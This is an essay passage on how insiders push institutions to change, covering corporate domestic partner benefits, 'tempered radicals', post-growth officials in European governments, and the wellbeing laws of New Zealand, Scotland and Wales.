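In 1990 no major American company offered health insurance to the partners of its gay and lesbian employees. Most working Americans get health insurance through an employer, and it often covers a husband or wife too, so a gay employee in effect earned less than a married colleague in the same job. By early 2004 more than 200 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, offered insurance to these partners. Both figures come from the sociologist Nicole Raeburn's *Working It Out* (2004). CNNMoney (2006) reports that 28 companies on the list offered such benefits in about 1996 and 263 did by June 2006.

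For her book, Raeburn surveyed nearly a hundred corporations with and without organised groups of gay employees, and interviewed activists and personnel executives. These groups, usually called networks, existed at two Fortune 1000 companies in 1980 and at 69 in 1998. She found that most companies that adopted partner benefits did so only after a network had pressed for them.

The networks mostly relied on persuasion. The Human Rights Campaign's *Establishing Domestic Partner Benefits*, a guide for employees, advised them to research the subject thoroughly, submit a detailed written proposal and argue that the benefits would help the company recruit and keep good staff. The Human Rights Campaign is the largest American gay rights organisation, so even quiet work inside companies drew on outside help. *Business as unusual*, an unfriendly article in the evangelical Christian magazine WORLD,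 similarly described companies moving step by step, beginning with a sympathetic group of employees, towards a policy that would have been unthinkable ten years before. Its reporters found that companies repeatedly said they needed the policy to remain competitive.

Once one firm in an industry offered partner benefits, executives at rival firms risked losing staff to it and could see that nothing terrible had happened. Companies also tended to use the leaders of their industry as a benchmark. In June 2000 Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler announced partner benefits together, so none of them had to risk going first.

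Political pressure from outside went both ways. From 1997 San Francisco required companies with city contracts to treat employees' domestic partners the same as spouses, so a firm that refused could lose business. But most voters were hostile to gay couples' claims. By the end of 2006, 26 of the 27 states that had voted on whether to ban gay marriage had banned it. Many large companies were therefore well ahead of the public, so general social progress cannot fully explain what they did.

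### Tempered radicals

In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), the management scholars Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called people like these employees "tempered radicals", meaning people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause that is at odds with its culture. They chose the word "tempered" for several of its meanings, since such people moderate what they say, have been toughened as steel is by heating and cooling, and are angry.

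A tempered radical's colleagues may think her an extremist while her friends in the movement think she has sold out, and each group can call her a hypocrite for what she does with the other. Meyerson and Scully also describe how cooptation can tempt her. She may decide to keep quiet until a promotion gives her more power, and by then have grown used to keeping quiet. She may also adopt her employer's vocabulary to be heard. They cite Carol Cohn, a scholar who spent time among American nuclear strategists, learned their jargon, and found she could hardly express her own objections in it.

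They recommend two habits in particular. The first is to pursue small wins, which are limited, concrete changes that a person can achieve without staking her job on them. A small win can also show her who her allies are and how strongly others will resist. The second is to keep close ties with people outside the institution who share the cause, since they can remind her of what she first wanted. The American officials and the gay employees did both. In Australia the outside ties weakened, and few of the federal offices survived.

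Scully also co-wrote a review of later research, *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024). The review covers insiders, including sustainability managers, who pursue social or environmental aims distinct from their company's main business, and examines how their local moves can lead to wider change. It combines existing studies and does not newly test whether insiders succeed. Its conclusions are more demanding than the 1995 advice. According to the Erb Institute's summary, efforts confined to one department, or announced only by top management, are unlikely to make a difference. Another summary, *How to enable insider social change agents* (2024), recommends a plan that connects each small win to a larger goal.

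Some of the reviewers seem to have become less confident in small wins. OMT, a group of management scholars, published a call for papers for a 2025 conference in which Heucher, Alt and Forrest Briscoe asked what locks insiders into repeating small wins. In *No job title required*, Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom (2026) wrote that incremental approaches to climate change and inequality were no longer sufficient. A company could mostly resolve one grievance by adopting partner benefits, but a small cut in its emissions leaves most of the problem in place and may give executives a reason to stop there.

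### Did these demands succeed because they were cheap?

A sceptic could accept this history and still doubt that it should encourage a reformer with a more ambitious demand, since institutions may have given these insiders what they wanted because it cost so little. The president of the Human Rights Campaign, in HuffPost's *Human Rights Campaign Report*, called the cost of partner benefits to an employer "minimal". The AIDS Fund's *Domestic Partner Benefits Fact Sheet* says that companies found it no more expensive to cover a partner than a spouse. Both organisations wanted employers to adopt the policy, so they had a motive to understate its cost, but the claim is plausible. Few employees were likely to enrol, and those who did usually had to pay income tax on the benefit.

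The feminists' demands cost much more, but much of that cost fell on people outside the institutions. When the EEOC enforced the ban on sex discrimination, private employers had to change their hiring, while the commission was only doing what Congress had created it to do. In Australia, femocrats were worried about poverty among single parents, but politicians would not spend public money on it, so one senior femocrat designed a scheme in which the tax office collected child support from the absent parent, usually the father. Many single parents received more money. But Sawer thinks resentment of the scheme fuelled a men's rights movement, which later won changes to child support and family law from the Howard government. A demand can cost an institution little because other people bear the cost, and those people may then organise against it.

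The best reply to the sceptic is that these institutions did not agree to change until somebody pressed them. They may have been able to agree because the changes demanded little of them, but that doesn't explain the timing. No major company offered partner benefits in 1990, even though they were not obviously more expensive then than in 2004. The EEOC had the legal power to act against separate job columns from the beginning but did so only in 1968, after the pickets.

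Besides spending money, a company that recognised gay couples in the 1990s risked offending customers. In 1997 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for a boycott of Disney partly because of its partner benefits. Reformers can also give companies more to lose by refusing. San Francisco's rule put city contracts at stake, and each company that adopted the benefits made it a little harder for its rivals to hold out. An insider whose demand looks too expensive or risky might therefore do better to increase what the institution would lose by refusing than to ask for less.

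The feminists and the gay employees showed that staff can win changes their employers would not have made unprompted. But they never had to ask an employer to act against its core aim, which is where this strategy reaches its limit. Ford could insure its employees' partners and still sell as many cars, and no government had to give up one of its main purposes to enforce equal treatment. Post-growth officials, and safety staff who want their lab to slow down, are asking their employers to act against a core aim.

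## Post-growth practitioners inside governments

Officials who doubt that their country should keep pursuing economic growth rarely say so directly at work. According to LSE's *Implementing Post-Growth* (2023), a presentation on European cities, city governments seldom use the term "post-growth", though many have adopted related ideas under milder names such as the wellbeing economy and Doughnut economics.

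*Wellbeing economy* (Fioramonti, Coscieme and colleagues, 2022) defines a wellbeing economy as one that pursues human and ecological wellbeing instead of material growth. It presents the idea's adaptable language as an advantage that helps it enter policy in very different countries. The Wellbeing Economy Alliance, a network of campaigners founded in 2018, promotes the idea internationally. The same year, it helped Scotland, Iceland and New Zealand form the Wellbeing Economy Governments group, which Wales and Finland later joined.

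Doughnut economics comes from a diagram the economist Kate Raworth drew for the charity Oxfam in 2012. Its inner ring is a floor of basic needs, such as food, housing and a political voice, and its outer ring is a ceiling of ecological limits, such as those on climate change. An economy should stay between the two. As Hot or Cool's *Doughnut Economics* explains, Raworth wants governments to stop chasing GDP but takes no side on whether it should rise or fall. She has said of degrowth, whose supporters want rich economies to use less energy and fewer materials, "It's not the intellectual position I have a problem with. It's the name".

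An official can propose a wellbeing strategy or a Doughnut for her city without starting an argument about growth, but a mayor or minister can accept either without expecting to change the budget.

### Eighteen interviews in eleven countries

*Towards post-growth policymaking* (Angresius, Buchs and colleagues, 2025) examines what helps and hinders such programmes. It draws on 18 interviews, held between November 2023 and March 2024, about 14 initiatives in nine European countries, New Zealand and Canada. Twelve interviewees were policymakers, four each from national, regional and local government. The other six were two academics and four experts, three of them from the Wellbeing Economy Alliance. Half the interviews concerned Doughnut economics and half the wellbeing economy.

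The researchers sorted the answers into three levels. Polity is the lasting structure within which a government works, including its institutions and the economy it depends on. Politics is the contest between people and groups, including over how to talk about the economy. Policy is the measures and tools that result.

| | Main barriers | Main enablers |
|---|---|---|
| **Polity** | Belief in growth, lack of money and staff time, departments that work separately, short-term thinking | Crises, laws that commit later governments |
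| **Politics** | Fear of criticising growth, loss of a friendly government, opposition from business | Committed individuals, high-level backing, alliances, widely agreeable ideas |
| **Policy** | Vague concepts, competing strategies | None |

The most important barriers were at the level of polity. One national official said colleagues regarded growth as "more important than nature" because they thought social progress required it. These colleagues may have cared about the same hospitals and pensions as the official. A government that relies on rising tax revenue to pay for them has a practical reason to fear low growth, whatever its ministers believe. In a separate paper on a new housing district in Freiburg, Schmid (2025) describes the local version of this problem, in which a town's ability to meet its responsibilities depends on how well markets perform.

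The same national official said that the finance ministry's thinking was old-fashioned, and added that "they have the money, so they have the power". Several initiatives had no permanent funding, and the people involved could already see them ending.

Even a well-funded programme could end up confined to one department. A local official said a city's environmental department had drawn up a Doughnut portrait, which shows how a place is doing against a social floor and an ecological ceiling. The city council did not reject the Doughnut, but it developed its own economic strategy without it, and the official did not expect the portrait to influence that strategy. This is the study's clearest example of what happened when a post-growth idea touched on a government's core aim.

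### Why no policy helped

Angresius and her colleagues found no enablers at the policy level, meaning that no interviewee mentioned an existing tool or measure that had made a post-growth initiative easier to start or carry out. Interviewees described confusion instead. A national official said that colleagues asked why they needed a wellbeing economy when they already had the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and a green transition. An expert from the Alliance complained that many wellbeing frameworks were only selections of indicators and did not state that the economy depends on society and the natural world.

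Angresius and colleagues conclude that post-growth researchers, who have put much of their effort into designing policies, might achieve more by studying the conditions under which a government could adopt them. This is plausible, but the empty box in the table partly reflects how Angresius's team sorted the answers. Two interviewees praised laws that commit a government to long-term goals, and one of them, a regional official, said that such a law shaped everything the government did. The team counted these laws as part of the polity, but someone had to draft them and get them passed, so an insider who wants to change the structure may have to begin with a policy.

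The researchers also allow that a modest policy can prepare the way for a bolder one. Their example is universal basic services, essentials that the state provides to everyone. People on high and low incomes would experience meeting a need outside the market, which might make them more willing to accept other such services. This is close to Meyerson and Scully's small wins, and carries the same risk that no further steps follow.

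### Patrons and enthusiasts

Although policies did not help, individual people did. A national official said that wherever the wellbeing economy had taken hold, there was usually "a president or a prime minister" behind it, or else a finance ministry or even a king. At lower levels, the programmes relied on staff who took them up because they cared, often on top of their existing work. Both kinds of support seemed to matter more than pressure from civil society, such as campaign groups and citizens' associations.

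Because the initiatives depended on patrons, several ran into trouble or ended when a friendly government changed or fell. A regional official recalled that a governing party's support had brought subsidies and let the work start faster, but had also kept it from reaching a broader public. Interviewees generally saw left-wing governments as supporters and right-wing ones as opponents, so a programme closely identified with one party was an obvious one for the next to cut. Australia's femocrats had the same experience after the 1996 election.

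The finding about civil society needs some caution. Most of the interviewees worked inside government, where they could see a prime minister save a programme but might not notice how years of campaigning had made the prime minister willing to do it. Banaszak and Freeman's disagreement about American feminism raised the same difficulty. Angresius and her colleagues also found that their interviewees had made little effort to work with outside groups, so civil society may have contributed little partly because few officials asked it to.

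An expert from the Alliance described a case that went differently. A mid-level civil servant brought together citizens and advocacy organisations to put pressure on the government, much as the American feminist officials had done, and the government eventually passed a wellbeing law.

### The trade-off between broad support and a bold demand

Officials who wanted to question growth found they could hardly do so openly. "It scares so much people to talk directly on that question," one local official said. An academic who studies Doughnut programmes thought that raising the question explicitly would end the conversation. Interviewees therefore began with points nearly everyone accepts, for example that people's health matters as well as their income.

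This approach wins allies, which makes a programme more likely to last, but it does not require them to agree on what the programme's terms mean. Colleagues whose job is to raise growth can adopt the new vocabulary while keeping their existing goals, so that a "wellbeing economy" comes to mean a growing economy with some extra statistics. The official who started the programme can object only by saying what she avoided saying at the start, which would offend people whose support she now needs.

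An expert at the Wellbeing Economy Alliance said that many people could sign up to the idea, which was "the strength and the weakness at the same time". The expert described this breadth as partly deliberate, but said it left the idea open to being "co-opted by the government" and by others who meant something different. Angresius and her colleagues conclude more generally that practitioners must balance winning wide support and making their project last against making bold demands and resisting cooptation.

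The interviews support one side of this trade-off better than the other. Serving officials described from experience how colleagues react to criticism of growth, and how little a programme's language can affect a city's economic plans. But the remark about cooptation came from a campaigner whose organisation wants governments to go further than they have, and the researchers generalised from it. The study also didn't compare outspoken programmes with cautious ones to see which lasted longer or changed more budgets, so the trade-off is an informed judgement by people close to the work, and its size is unknown. There may be places where an official could speak far more plainly at little risk.

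Outside observers also find it hard to tell whether an official has diluted her demand if she hid it from the start. If she asked only for a wellbeing strategy and got one, the documents will record a success, whether or not she still privately hopes to end the pursuit of growth. After enough years of using the agreed language, she may not be sure herself whether she still hopes for that.

Some evidence suggests that cautious language can change an institution. A national official said that since the wellbeing programme began, colleagues had raised different considerations in conversation and balanced competing objectives differently in their papers. If that is right, the programme influenced people who would have dismissed an attack on growth. The evidence would be stronger if the official had named a decision that changed as a result.

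Every initiative in the study belonged to a government, so the study gives no direct evidence about reformers in companies, even if some of them describe their position in similar words. Governments depend on growth for revenue, but they also answer to voters and can pass laws that bind everyone. A company cannot pass laws, and it may lose customers to a rival if it alone restrains itself.

### What officials advise, and what researchers advise

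A later study, *Change from within?* (Angresius, Buchs and O'Neill, 2026), is based on interviews with 41 post-growth-minded civil servants and elected officials in seven European countries. Elected officials tended to feel freer to speak out, while civil servants more often promoted their ideas indirectly. This makes sense because a politician can win votes with a controversial view, whereas a civil servant, who is supposed to serve any government, has little to gain from one. Both groups looked for allies inside and outside their institutions.

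Angresius and Buchs, in *Which language and arguments are most useful to support post-growth approaches*, report preliminary advice from more than 50 interviews, including some with people in civil society. Their interviewees suggest connecting post-growth ideas to problems that every department has, such as a lack of staff and resources, and redefining familiar goals such as efficiency and resilience so they no longer imply growth. They find local government easier to persuade than higher levels because it focuses on solving practical problems. They also advise offering a hopeful picture of a post-growth society instead of criticising growth directly.

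The 2025 study ends by suggesting nearly the opposite, that initiatives could openly criticise the continuous pursuit of growth. The academics who wrote it will not have to defend such criticism to a finance minister, so the officials probably know more about the consequences of speaking plainly. But the officials have a reason to prefer advice that keeps their working lives pleasant, and they might overestimate the hostility they would meet.

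Survey evidence gives a little support to the second possibility. Paulson and Büchs (2022), in *Public acceptance of post-growth*, used a 2017 survey of 34 European countries and found that on average 60.5 percent of people favoured post-growth. The question was whether they would put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth, which is much easier to agree to than a smaller pension. Support was also lower among disadvantaged people, who have the most to fear from a fall in living standards. The public may therefore be more open to post-growth than officials' colleagues are, but the figure is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a particular cut, and the resistance officials face every day comes from their colleagues.

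### How governments changed the campaigners' language

The Alliance and the governments it brought together use the same vocabulary, so researchers can compare what campaigners and people in power mean by a wellbeing economy. *Barriers to adopting wellbeing-economy narratives* (Mason and Büchs, 2023) makes this comparison using 27 documents and eight interviews, nearly all collected in 2020.

They first looked at how governments use GDP as a measure. A government can use GDP alone, treat it as the main indicator among several, give it the same weight as the others, or abandon it. The Alliance wanted governments to give it equal weight or abandon it. The governments mostly fell between treating it as the main indicator and giving it equal weight. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, then Iceland's prime minister, said that GDP was "always going to be the most significant one". Wales went furthest, with national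 indicators that included disposable income but not GDP.

The Alliance and the governments were further apart on growth as a goal. The Alliance wanted governments to put human and ecological wellbeing first, but none of the governments explicitly questioned the pursuit of growth. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, said growth was important but not the only important thing. A representative of the Alliance said governments keep the noun "growth" and put beautiful adjectives in front of it, such as "green" and "inclusive".

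The governments spoke at most of reforming capitalism, while the Alliance called for transforming the whole economic system. Yet the Alliance generally avoided the word "capitalism" and wrote about "the system" instead. Campaigners outside government evidently soften their language too when they want ministers to listen.

Fioramonti and his colleagues had been more optimistic about these governments, writing in 2022 that members of the group were already carrying out policies meant to replace GDP growth as the main goal of their economies. Mason and Büchs found no sign of this in what the governments said, and suggested that the earlier paper had described the governments only in general terms. Anders Hayden and Clay Dasilva concluded that the governments had taken a "weak post-growth" position, adding social and ecological goals but still treating growth as important.

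Hayden, in *Buzzword or breakthrough beyond growth?* (2025), asks whether the spread of the wellbeing economy is a breakthrough for post-growth ideas or whether the mainstream has emptied the concept of meaning. Mason and Büchs's comparison is evidence against a breakthrough, at least up to 2020. It is weaker evidence that the concept was emptied, because it shows a difference at one moment rather than a change over time. The governments may have had a milder idea in mind when they joined. Campaigners would still consider this a kind of cooptation, but it would not mean that power had gradually weakened the officials' ambitions.

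Mason and Büchs think that the officials who promote the wellbeing economy probably agree with the Alliance in general terms, because they chose to join a group under its guidance. But a government might also join because the label is attractive and commits it to little. The interviews show that supporters were a minority in their own institutions. One interviewee described a "fairly precious group of civil servants" who saw the need for change, surrounded by colleagues whose economics training had taught them to value growth. Another said that treasury officials were keen on cost-benefit analysis and did not want the wellbeing agenda to distract from it.

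Mason and Büchs point out the resulting paradox that a prime minister or senior civil servant has far more power over decisions than a campaigner, but less freedom to say what those decisions should be. By the time their article appeared, three of the five governments' leaders had stepped down: Sturgeon, Jacinda Ardern in New Zealand and Sanna Marin in Finland. It was not clear how much of the agenda would outlast them.

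One of the two authors, Milena Büchs, disclosed in the article that she was an unpaid member of the Alliance's network. She also co-wrote all three of Angresius's interview studies. Much of the research on this trade-off therefore comes from a small circle of people who sympathise with the reformers. Their sympathy may have helped officials talk frankly, and their conclusions are hardly flattering to the cause. But a researcher who favoured growth might have asked whether some colleagues who resisted had good arguments.

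### Two towns that left growth alone

In *The spectre of growth in urban transformations*, Schmid (2025) studied what happens when a town adopts the Doughnut and avoids the subject of growth. His two cases were Tomelilla in southern Sweden, which used the Doughnut in building a new school, and the German spa town of Bad Nauheim, which launched a large public participation programme around it.

He found both halves of the trade-off in the two towns. Many kinds of people could take part because nobody had to oppose growth. But nobody seriously discussed growth either, and since both towns were used to pursuing it, pro-growth views continued largely unchallenged. Two small towns can't show how often this happens, although the city whose council wrote a separate economic strategy fits the pattern. PD's *Doughnut Economics as a Strategic Compass* (2022), a report by a German consultancy for public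 bodies that also covers Bad Nauheim, praises the Doughnut as a communications tool but warns that it "doesn't make decisions or resolve conflicts". For example, a town can use the Doughnut to consider both new housing and the meadow it would replace, but must still choose between them.

Schmid's remedy is to be openly sceptical of growth without starting by declaring opposition to it. He calls this the secularisation of growth, by analogy with a society that stops treating a religion as beyond question. Angresius and colleagues summarise his strategy in five steps, illustrated here with a town deciding whether to build a business park.

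1. **Disambiguation.** Officials ask what people mean by growth. Supporters of the business park might mean more jobs, more tax revenue or more residents, and these do not always go together.
2. **Scrutinisation.** They examine how the priority of growth already shapes decisions. Perhaps the town has always sold land to whichever firm promises the most revenue.
3. **Acknowledgement.** They admit where this priority conflicts with other goals the town has adopted, such as protecting farmland or keeping rents down.
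4. **Partitioning.** They pick out the areas where pursuing growth does more harm than good, and try something else there. The town might stop building on open land but continue to attract firms to empty buildings.
5. **Generalisation.** They ask how far the town as a whole depends on growth, and how it could pay for its services with less of it.

The order is sensible because even a keen supporter of growth can accept the first two steps, which require only clarity. By the third, the conflict arises from the town's own commitments rather than from an activist's arguments. An official who follows the steps also leaves a record of what she was trying to do, so others can later see where she stopped.

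The steps get harder, and the first real sacrifice comes only at the fourth, so a town could hold workshops on the meaning of growth for years without reaching it. A town may also be unable to complete the fifth step alone, because national law usually determines which taxes it can raise. The plan is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested the full sequence yet. An official could improve her chances by deciding in advance when she expects to reach the fourth step and telling someone outside the town hall.

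### When to compromise

Some supporters of degrowth would avoid cooptation by working only with people who share their values. In *Problematising degrowth strategising*, Bärnthaler (2024) finds this attitude in parts of *Degrowth & Strategy*, a 2022 book by more than 40 scholars. One contributor warns against letting reform become "a less radical compromise", and others want the movement to decide by consensus.

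Bärnthaler replies that this can build communities but not a society. In a society, people who dislike one another's way of life must still accept common rules, and they will never reach a consensus on religion, taxes or how much to consume. A reformer can hope for consent, meaning that most people do not actively oppose the change. He draws on the political economist Hubert Buch-Hansen, who thinks that a shift to degrowth would require a deep crisis, an alternative programme, a broad coalition and wide consent, and that only the first two exist. To get the other two, Bärnthaler argues, degrowth supporters will have to compromise with people who do not share their values. He adds a fifth requirement that many of them find uncomfortable, the will to use state power and coerce opponents.

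The argument is a good answer to anyone who treats every concession as cooptation, since a movement that refuses to compromise and never wins protects nobody from climate change. But it only partly applies to the officials in these studies, because much of what they describe was one-sided concession rather than compromise. When a ministry adopts the word "wellbeing" but continues to plan for growth, it has conceded nothing to the reformers, who have given up their main demand, at least in public.

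Vague language can still sometimes produce real change. In *Exploring the politics of degrowth*, Pollex and Berker examined national policies in Austria and Sweden that encourage people to repair goods instead of replacing them. Ambiguity helped because supporters could back the policies for different reasons. A repair subsidy can please both someone who wants people to buy less and someone who wants more work for local repair shops. Unlike a wellbeing strategy, the policy does the same thing whatever its supporters' reasons. Once parliament has passed it, nobody can change what it does by redefining a word, though a later government can still repeal it.

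An official who has to be vague can also rely on others to state the full demand. CUSP's *Bringing postgrowth research into policy*, a set of recommendations from a British research centre, advises combining an inside track of private meetings and lasting relationships with an outside track of public campaigning. Angresius and her colleagues likewise recommend closer alliances with civil society. The American feminist officials could work quietly because NOW was demanding equality in the street, so everyone knew the full demand and could see how much of it the government had met. Many of the post-growth officials had no such movement behind them, and the best-known campaign for a wellbeing economy had chosen its words carefully so that it could work with governments.

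## What became of wellbeing programmes in New Zealand, Scotland, Wales and the EU

New Zealand, Scotland and Wales all joined the Wellbeing Economy Governments group. By 2026, New Zealand had repealed its wellbeing law, the Scottish Parliament had refused to pass one, and Wales still had the law it passed in 2015. Officials told Angresius and colleagues that programmes suffer when a patron loses power and that a law can bind later governments. These outcomes can be used to check both claims.

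### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand's programme had the backing of Jacinda Ardern, the Labour prime minister from 2017, and later of a law. Her government built its 2019 Wellbeing Budget on the Living Standards Framework, which the Treasury had set up in 2011, under the centre-right National Party, to track wellbeing across generations. Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an opinion piece by Gail Duncan from September 2026, lists the Budget's aims as better mental health, child wellbeing, support for marginalised groups, a sustainable economy and employment. Duncan puts the spending at about NZ$26 billion over four years. Some of that would probably have gone to hospitals and schools under any government, so the figure is a poor guide to what the new approach changed.

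In June 2020 the New Zealand Parliament passed the *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*, which added three duties to the country's main law on government money.

- Before each Budget, the finance minister had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide it.
- With the Budget, the government had to explain how those objectives had guided its decisions.
- By the end of 2022, and at least every four years after that, the Treasury had to report on the state of wellbeing in New Zealand and the risks to it.

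The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing, and to anything else the government thought would support long-term wellbeing. The law did not rank any of these above growth or require a government to change its spending.

National returned to power after the 2023 election, leading a three-party coalition, and inherited these duties. Its first Budget had three general goals: a more productive economy, more efficient public services and tighter control of public spending. An annex, the New Zealand Government's *Government goals and wellbeing objectives* (2024), stated that "these goals are also the Government's wellbeing objectives". That sentence largely met the legal requirements. The annex shows that ministers still used the word "wellbeing" where the law required it, applying it to goals they already had, although Duncan complains that the new government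 erased the word from all its communications.

The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) argued for repeal, using this relabelling as evidence that the duties only added complexity. It also cited an assessment by Derek Gill, who found that wellbeing budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to major Budget decisions, though it had affected a few small programmes. The Treasury considered making the duties stricter instead, by having Parliament define wellbeing, remove the clause that let in almost any objective, and require governments to name outcomes that voters could later check. It preferred repeal, partly because it thought later governments would be more likely to overturn strict rules.

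The Treasury had an interest in the answer because it wrote more of these long-range reports than other departments did, and repeal would spare it one. Its own reviewers also faulted it for consulting hardly anyone outside the public service. But Gill's finding is damaging regardless of where it was published. If the law never changed a major Budget, its supporters lost less in the repeal than their protests suggested. WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance Act Submission*, from New Zealand campaigners for a wellbeing economy, called the change "a significant step backward".

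Parliament passed the repeal on 31 March 2026. In the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), the finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services were what advanced wellbeing, and that the Treasury should stop spending time on "hazy feel-good ideas". The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which also deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading, took effect on 1 July, exactly six years after the duties began.

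A separate 2018 law required the government to set targets for reducing child poverty and to report on them with each Budget. The new government complied, but its reporting apparently lost much of its content. Duncan notes that the report shrank from 13 pages in the 2023 Budget to a four-page booklet in 2024.

The election of November 2026 has not reopened the question. The coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, but MacManus (2026) sees no path for Labour and its allies to form a government (*The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Willis lost her place in Parliament (Manhire, 2026, *Who won the 2026 election?*). By the end of November, National was negotiating with a smaller party, Opportunity, and Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before January (*Kingmaker or spoiler?*).

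Labour never questioned growth as a goal, so the post-growth demand had already lost its main point under that government. National then abolished the milder programme that remained. It did so openly and did not want to benefit from the reformers' reputation, so the reformers were defeated rather than coopted. The relabelling of 2024 looks more like cooptation, because ministers kept the reformers' term and dropped its meaning, but they gained little from it beyond compliance with a law they intended to repeal.

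### Scotland's title and its two bills

Scotland's programme weakened even though the governing party did not change. Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister and leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), had promoted the wellbeing economy abroad, including in a 2019 TED talk. When Humza Yousaf succeeded her in March 2023, he made Neil Gray cabinet secretary for "wellbeing economy, fair work and energy". In May 2024 John Swinney replaced Yousaf and gave the economy post to Kate Forbes, dropping "wellbeing" from the title after about fourteen months. A leader can remove a title in one reshuffle, without a vote. The British and American governments similarly removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

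Legislation might have lasted longer. According to North Edinburgh News' *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*, which gives the sponsor's side of the story, the SNP had promised a wellbeing and sustainable development bill in its manifesto. The government consulted on one in 2023 but did not proceed. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member, had been working on her own bill since 2021 and introduced it in March 2025. The Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025) would have made public bodies take account of the need to promote wellbeing and sustainable development. It would also have created a Future Generations Commissioner to publish guidance and promote these aims.

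Boyack said the deputy first minister had assured her that the government would work with her constructively, but the government came out against the bill. On 22 January 2026 the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill's general principles by 91 votes to 25, which ended it. The SNP had far fewer than 91 votes, so members of other parties must have opposed the bill too. Some may have had reasons unrelated to growth, such as the cost of another commissioner.

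Three weeks later the same Parliament passed the Community Wealth Building Bill with no votes against. Community wealth building means directing public spending, jobs and ownership towards local people and firms. The Orkney News' *A Scotland first* (2026) quotes the minister, Ivan McKee, describing it as an approach that "can deliver sustainable growth". The bill may do local economies a lot of good, but McKee presented it as a way to get growth, while the bill to create a commissioner for future generations failed.

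Of the three countries, Scotland comes closest to cooptation. The SNP took up the campaigners' language, got international attention from it, promised a law and then voted against one. It governed throughout, so the programme's supporters inside government could not blame another party. The case is still not clear-cut, because Sturgeon said from the start that growth mattered and her government never promised to give it up. Swinney may also simply have disagreed with his predecessors about priorities.

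### What the Welsh Act requires

Wales was the first to put its programme into law. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven national goals, including a more prosperous, more equal and healthier Wales and a thriving Welsh language. None of the seven requires Wales to stop pursuing growth. Public bodies such as councils and health boards must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals. They must also follow five ways of working: thinking long term, preventing problems, connecting their objectives, collaborating, and involving the people affected.

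The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whose powers are modest. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, the commissioner's office sorts Welsh commissioners into three types. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. Champions defend the rights of a particular group, such as children. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, the weakest type, and works more like a coach.

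The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to investigate a public body. The body must take part and respond to the recommendations, but it need not carry them out. By March 2026 commissioners had used the power twice, both times under Sophie Howe, the first commissioner. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make bodies act. But reviews are expensive, ministers control the budget, and a change in accounting rules has stopped the office from setting money aside for them. The office has since listed another review, titled *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* (2026).

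Courts can do little more to enforce the Act. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, told the committee that judges could probably enforce some parts of it, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties are about procedure. If a council approved a building without considering the long term, a judge might order it to decide again, and it could then consider the long term and approve the same building. Nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a public body's decision, though campaigners have tried with planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, said the lack of enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice", because the purpose was to encourage better decisions.

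After ten years, Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act has had mixed results. The Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was changing conversations, long-term planning and some daily decisions, but was not producing the intended system-wide change. The Future Generations Commissioner, Derek Walker, said Wales was not on track to meet the Act's seven goals. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which a public body uses the Act's vocabulary while acting in ways that undermine it. In the Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, said the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

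### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act most often credit it with stopping a motorway. The Welsh government had long planned an M4 relief road south of Newport, across the Gwent Levels wetlands, at a cost of well over £1 billion. Howe argued at the public inquiry that the road did not meet the needs of future generations. The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan in June 2019.

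Drakeford refused the road mainly because of its cost, but said he would have refused it even with the money available because he gave environmental harm more weight than the inspector had. This was a large concession on a project that its backers defended as good for the economy, and the Act gave opponents legal terms for their case and an official who could use them in public. It is much less clear that the Act decided the outcome. Drakeford's predecessor, Carwyn Jones, had promoted the road while the Act was in force, and Jones's government had argued that the two were compatible. Drakeford had been first minister for only six months when he refused it, so the change of leader may explain more than the law does. Several witnesses to the Senedd committee, including Howe, acknowledged that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

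The refusal did not settle the argument about the road for good. In October 2026, ahead of an announcement about the M4, Walker issued a warning, *Don't take Wales backwards* (2026), and said that the government's transport plans must pass a future generations test. He had no power to block a road that failed the test.

### How much protection a law gives

The Welsh Act has outlasted both of the other programmes, but it has faced less political opposition. Labour led every Welsh government from 2015 until the election of May 2026, so the party that passed the Act oversaw it for eleven years. A government led by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, then took over, and by September Buckland-Jones (2026) was already asking in *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment* whether it was doing enough. The Act was still in force that autumn, so it has survived one change of governing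 party, but it has not yet faced a government as hostile to it as National was to New Zealand's law.

A hostile government in New Zealand could remove the wellbeing duties because an ordinary majority can repeal an ordinary law. The law still slowed ministers down, and removing the duties took more than two and a half years from the change of government. The Treasury had to publish its reasons, opponents could make submissions, and members of Parliament had to vote in public. Scotland's cabinet title disappeared without any of this. For reformers, the most reliable benefit of a law may be that opponents have to say openly what they are abolishing and why.

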